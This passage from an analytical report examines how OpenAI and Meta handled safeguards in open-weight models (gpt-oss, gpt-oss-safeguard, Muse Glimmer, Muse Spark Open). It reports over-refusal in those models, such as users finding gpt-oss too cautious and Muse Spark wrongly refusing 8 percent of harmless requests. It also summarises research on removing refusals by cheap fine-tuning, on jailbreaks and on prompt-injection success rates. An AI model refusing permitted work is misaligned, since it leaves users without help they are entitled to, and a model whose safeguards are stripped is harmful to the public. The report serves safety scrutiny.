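Roe and colleagues also reported that users complained gpt-oss was too cautious to be useful, as people had about Llama 2. OpenAI's model card reports how often the models avoided unsafe answers, but not how often they refused harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues had published XSTest, a test for such refusals, two years earlier, and Meta had reported a false refusal rate for Llama 3. The work on over-refusal in Llama therefore had no visible effect on OpenAI's documentation.

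OpenAI already knew about one weakness reported in the competition entries. It trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions take priority over the user's. In the model card, OpenAI disclosed that gpt-oss was generally worse at this than o4-mini and said that more research was needed to find out why. Both ndurner's entry and the one by Ye and a colleague reported problems with the hierarchy. If a future open-weight model follows it better, the timing alone will therefore not show that the competition was responsible.

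### A filter that reads the rules

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a companion safeguard that also comes in two sizes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to label text. An application's operator gives the model a written policy and the text to check, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before producing a label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this "bring-your-own-policy".

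For example, a video-game forum could write a policy that allows messages about killing characters but forbids threats against other players. If people started using a new slang term for such threats, the operator could add it to the policy that day. A conventional filter learns from thousands of labelled examples and would need further training. Llama Guard also takes its hazard categories from the prompt, but Meta trained the first version to write the label immediately. OpenAI's model reasons before it writes the label, which lets the operator see why it reached a decision but takes more computing.

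The flexibility comes with lower accuracy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version got 46.3 percent of cases right on an internal OpenAI test involving several policies, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-5, a much larger hosted model. OpenAI acknowledged that filters trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks, so the reasoning approach is most useful to operators who lack such data or often change their rules.

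OpenAI developed the filter with ROOST, a non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox had formed in February 2025 to share safety tools, and did not present it as a response to the competition. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) describes months of joint work to publish a core part of the safety system that OpenAI already used in its products. The competition had opened less than three months earlier, so OpenAI probably had the tool, and perhaps the plan to release it, before it read the entries.

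OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the gpt-oss-safeguard filter has sections on jailbreaks and the instruction hierarchy, two areas that competition entrants had attacked. But OpenAI had tested the original gpt-oss in both areas before the competition, so the sections are not evidence that the entries changed its tests. At most, gpt-oss-safeguard is a matching change, and only loosely, because it does not alter gpt-oss's refusals. Like Llama Guard, it helps only operators who choose to run it.

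### No successor to test

Testing whether the competition improved OpenAI's open-weight models would require running the winning attacks, and close variants of them, on a later general-purpose open-weight model. OpenAI does not seem to have released one. In April 2026, OpenAI still presented gpt-oss on its Hugging Face page as its new open-weight language models. That spring, a user of its forum asked for a successor with 48 billion parameters in a post titled *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. The releases listed on OpenAI's research page from 9 July to 4 November 2026 include several GPT-6 models but none with open weights.

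The filter can't be treated as a successor to gpt-oss, because OpenAI built it from the same models and trained it to label text. A difference in how it responds to an attack could come from being trained for a different task. OpenAI may also have used the competition's findings in its hosted models, but outsiders would find that hard to establish because they cannot examine those weights and OpenAI changes the models and the filters around them at the same time.

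A successor to gpt-oss would also face a harder version of the malicious fine-tuning test. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues left out the third category in OpenAI's framework, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because they considered gpt-oss far from the High level. In November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra, which it offers only through its own services. OpenAI says Astra is the first model released outside the company to reach the High level in that category, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*. If OpenAI published the weights of a model close to that level, it could no longer leave the category out, and comparing the model with OpenAI's best hosted one would not show that it was below High. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level, and wrote that developers would then probably need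 new safeguards, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

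## What do Meta's 2026 open-weight releases do about removable safeguards?

Meta released two open-weight models in 2026, Muse Glimmer in August and Muse Spark Open in October. By then it had a policy of testing such models against attackers who retrain them, a kind of test it had not reported for Llama 3. But Meta describes no test of a retrained copy in Muse Glimmer's model card. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training but did not claim in the announcement that the model's refusals were harder to remove.

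### Muse Spark's "high risk" rating

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence, as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (2025). On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Fortune (2026) described the model, which ran the Meta AI assistant, as primarily an in-house tool. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

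Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives a good safety reason for keeping the weights private. Meta could not rule out that the model would materially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so it rated Muse Spark "high risk" in that area before safeguards. It rated the risks from cybersecurity and loss of control, where people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down, "moderate or lower". Meta judged that safeguards reduced the chemical and biological risk to "moderate or lower" as well, and released the model inside its assistant.

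In its launch post, Meta attributed Muse Spark's refusals to data filtering, safety training and "system-level guardrails". It also monitored for people who repeatedly tried to misuse the assistant. The guardrails and the monitoring depended on Meta running the model on its own servers, so a downloaded copy would not have included them.

The filtering left a lot of knowledge in place. Muse Spark scored 88.4 percent on WMDP-Bio, the biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues used in Deep Ignorance, which is almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta may have removed more hazardous material that these questions do not cover, but the filtering did not bring the model below "high risk" without other safeguards.

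### A policy for attackers who retrain the model

Meta made these judgements under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of a policy formerly called the Frontier AI Framework. Meta had updated the policy for Muse Spark. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it covers the company's most advanced models whether or not they are released openly.

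In the policy, Meta describes specific scenarios in which a model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping a small group with little training carry out complex biological work. A model is "high risk" if releasing it could contribute substantially to one of these scenarios. Meta may release such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

Meta says it typically assigns the rating by testing a version of the model without safety measures. This avoids mistaking a refusal for a lack of knowledge, but it does not show what an attacker could add by training the model further. For open-weight releases, the policy therefore also commits Meta to training the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. When Meta tests the safeguards, it will also consider attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training.

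These commitments are close to what the Palisade researchers asked of developers in 2023, and to the malicious fine-tuning test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. When Meta set out the commitments, it named the flaw that the Llama experiments had exposed but did not mention the experiments. The policy is therefore an acknowledged response, although it changes how Meta tests its models and does not make refusals harder to remove.

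A model that Meta rated "high risk" before safeguards would have trouble qualifying for open release if Meta applied the policy strictly. In Meta's example of an acceptable result on BioTIER, a test that includes requests for information that could support the development of biological weapons, the model refuses or answers safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time under a typical set of attacks. Lermen and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 2 refused less than 1 percent of harmful requests, and a model that lost its refusals as completely would fall far short of 40 percent.

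Meta's example does not specify whether the "typical" attacks include fine-tuning. If they do, ordinary refusal training could almost never be enough for a high-risk open-weight model. If they include only prompts, a model could pass even though anyone with the weights could remove its refusals.

### What Muse Glimmer knows and what it refuses

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a home computer with a good graphics card. Meta made it by distillation, which means training it on the output of a larger model, Muse Spark. The model card, as copied on Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B* page, says Glimmer does not count as "Frontier AI" under Meta's policy because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated its risk "moderate or lower" in all three risk areas.

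For the chemical and biological rating, Meta tested Glimmer's scientific knowledge and its ability to find mistakes in laboratory work. The table compares its scores with those of two models of similar size, the much larger Kimi K3, and Muse Spark, whose scores come from Meta's earlier report.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions (WMDP-Bio) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
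| Chemistry questions (WMDP-Chem) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistakes in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% | 49.7% |
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 55.7% |

These are knowledge scores, which measure how often a model answers correctly. A refusal score measures how often it declines a dangerous request or answers it safely. Meta reported that Muse Spark refused or safely answered 98.0 percent of BioTIER requests. Meta tested the deployed assistant, so the result reflects the guardrails on its servers as well as the model's training.

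Dombrowski and colleagues found with Llama 3 that removing refusals hardly changes a model's knowledge. Glimmer's biology score of 86.5 percent is therefore a reasonable guide to the knowledge of a copy with its refusals removed. A high refusal score would only show how Glimmer behaves for people who don't modify its weights.

A knowledge test can still give a misleadingly low score if the model refuses to answer. Meta left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 out of its comparison of chemical and biological ability because the model refused so many of the questions. A score can also be misleadingly high, because a model can guess some of the biology answers from the options alone.

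An attacker can add to a model's knowledge through further training, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss, so even a perfectly measured knowledge score is not an upper limit. Meta's table gives a fair idea of what Glimmer could answer after someone removed its refusals, but not of what it might answer after further training on specialist documents.

Meta concluded from the comparison that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats, because it performed about as well as other models of its size and worse than Kimi K3 on every test. This argument has the same weakness as OpenAI's for gpt-oss, which is that each release makes the next one look less significant. Glimmer also came within three percentage points of Kimi K3 on two of the six tests in the table, so an attacker without the hardware for a very large model could now get similar results on those tests at home.

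### Two ratings taken from Muse Spark

According to Unsloth's copy of the card, Meta inferred that Glimmer's other two risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, were "moderate or lower" because Glimmer was broadly weaker than Muse Spark, which had received those ratings. Meta did not base these ratings for Glimmer on separate tests for those risks.

The inference is unsound because Meta released the two models differently. It rated Muse Spark as part of a service it controlled. Meta based the cybersecurity rating mainly on the model's limited ability. The model solved 65.4 percent of the hacking challenges in the CyBench test on the first attempt, compared with the 93.0 percent that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark solved none of the ten scenarios in a harder test. Meta also counted the model's refusals and its own monitoring as protection, but a person running Glimmer at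 home can remove the refusals, and Meta cannot monitor what they do.

Meta's policy also requires an extra test for open-weight models. For a model inside its own assistant, Meta measures hacking ability with suitable tools and software. For an open-weight model, it also measures what the model can do after fine-tuning. Meta inferred Glimmer's rating from that of Muse Spark, for which the policy did not require the fine-tuning test. The policy did not strictly apply to Glimmer, but outsiders had shown that removing refusals from smaller models was cheap.

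The rating may still be right. OpenAI spent heavily on training gpt-oss to hack and got only a small improvement, so fine-tuning would probably not make a model that is weak at hacking dangerous. Meta could have checked this for a model of Glimmer's size at modest cost. If Unsloth's copy of the card is complete, Meta reported no test of Glimmer after hostile fine-tuning in any of the three areas.

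The card focuses more on risks that worry the person running the model. It includes scores for protecting private information and resisting prompt injection. In one test, hidden instructions succeeded against Glimmer 28.4 percent of the time, compared with 25.6 percent for Gemma and 40.3 percent for Qwen. Users want these protections and have no reason to remove them. Meta also trained Glimmer to refuse harmful requests, but gave no refusal rate in the card and strongly recommended that businesses add their own guardrails. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Glimmer with input and output filters, so those tests do not show how Glimmer behaves on its own.

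### Extra training for Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, which had come out in August. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and Meta built it for programming and long, multi-step tasks. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that open weights carry "their own considerations", and that it had given the model additional safety training for that reason.

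Meta's PyTorch team, which maintains widely used software for building AI models, wrote in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that the training should make the model more resistant to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". This addresses a weakness of companion safeguards such as Llama Guard, which protect an application only if somebody installs them. Meta acknowledged that the change responds to this weakness but credited no outside researcher.

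In Meta's April tests, another language model attacked Muse Spark over several turns of conversation, and 44.6 percent of the attacks succeeded, compared with 37.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark did much better on requests to misuse it for hacking. Those attacks succeeded 9.0 percent of the time against the model alone and 8.2 percent against the full assistant, so the assistant's guardrails added little protection.

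More refusal training can help when people use Muse Spark Open unmodified, including through Together AI, Groq and other companies that host it. The training may also have made the model refuse more harmless requests. Muse Spark had wrongly refused 8.0 percent of the requests in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, about four times the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. Meta did not say in its announcement whether the new training had changed that rate.

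Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards in open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because people can bypass them. That is too strong for businesses that use a model without modifying it, but it is close to the truth for someone who sets out to misuse one, because an attacker can change the same weights that the extra safety training changed. Neither Meta's announcement nor the PyTorch team's post mentions tamper resistance. Both encourage people to fine-tune the model, and the PyTorch team released software for doing so on the same day.

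Muse Spark Open's size gives it some protection. It has nearly 12 times as many parameters as the largest Llama models that Lermen's and Arditi's teams altered, so an attacker would need much more memory. Still, Arditi's team spent less than $5 on editing its Llama model, and a skilled person could rent the necessary hardware. Meta says the unaltered Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end Apple desktops.

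### How did the open version qualify?

Meta had rated the first Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological threats before safeguards were applied. In July, Meta (2026) again relied on several layers of safeguards to reduce the remaining risk of Muse Spark 1.1 to "moderate or lower". Three months later, it announced that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release under a newer policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

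This could have happened in several ways. Meta might have found that, before safeguards, the open model was less dangerous than its predecessors. It might have attacked the model by fine-tuning it and found that the safeguards held, which would be remarkable given how earlier defences had failed. It might also have tested the safeguards only against prompts, or set different thresholds in the newer policy. In its announcement, Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" but did not give a rating before safeguards or describe a fine-tuning test. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon".

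Publishing the weights before the full report weakens outside scrutiny, because Meta cannot withdraw Muse Spark Open if a reader finds a serious mistake. Meta's report on the first Muse Spark is dated 20 days after that model's launch, but Meta could still have changed or withdrawn the assistant. In its April policy, Meta promised to update its report promptly when it moved a model from closed to open release, and to publish reports "in a timely manner", which does not necessarily mean before the weights.

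The most useful figures in the full report would be the model's biology and chemistry scores after Meta had removed its refusals and trained it in those subjects, and the share of refusals that remained after fine-tuning. Outsiders can measure how many refusals remain after several kinds of edit, as Young did, but not the effect of the extra safety training. That would require the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 without the extra training, which Meta has not released.

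In the announcement, Meta called open releases "part of how safety work advances across the field", which echoes its July 2023 claim that it would learn from outsiders. Meta did not name any outside finding that had shaped the model.

### Safety and commercial reasons for keeping models closed

Meta launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, shortly before Muse Spark Open and kept it closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not release its most advanced technology openly for reasons of security and performance.

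Meta's rating supports the safety explanation for the first Muse Spark. Publishing a model that might help with a biological attack, with refusals that anyone could remove, would have been hard to reconcile with the policy Meta announced that day. The case for keeping that level of ability private had weakened by August, because Kimi K3 was available to download and scored higher than the April version of Muse Spark on three of the six tests in the table. Even in April, Meta had tested an unnamed open-source model that outscored Muse Spark 56.3 to 50.0 on the practical obstacles to a biological attack.

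The same timing suits a company that wants to sell its best work and give away what competitors already offer. Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* reports that Meta had hired Wang in a deal valued at $14 billion because Zuckerberg thought the company was falling behind. By August, Zuckerberg was presenting openness as an advantage over Meta's rivals. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that he argued in an essay published with Glimmer that a few companies or governments should not control advanced AI. Meta said that day that it planned to release weights for a version of Muse Spark within weeks.

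The licence for Muse Spark Open shows a commercial motive more clearly. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model through an online service. This stops large cloud companies from profiting from Meta's work without paying, but because the rule depends on revenue, it does nothing to stop a small group from misusing the model. Glimmer, which is smaller and less valuable, has a permissive licence with no such limit.

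Both motives probably influenced what Meta kept closed, and they are hard to separate because its most capable models are likely to be both the most dangerous and the most valuable. Muse Wonder would be a better test of those motives if Meta published the model's pre-safeguard risk rating. A "moderate or lower" rating, after the fine-tuning that Meta's April policy requires for open releases, would suggest that Meta kept the model closed mainly for commercial reasons. A "high" rating would support Wang's explanation, but if Muse Spark Open had the same rating, it would be unclear why additional refusal training had been enough for that model. TechCentral.ie reports that Meta has not published performance data for Muse Wonder.
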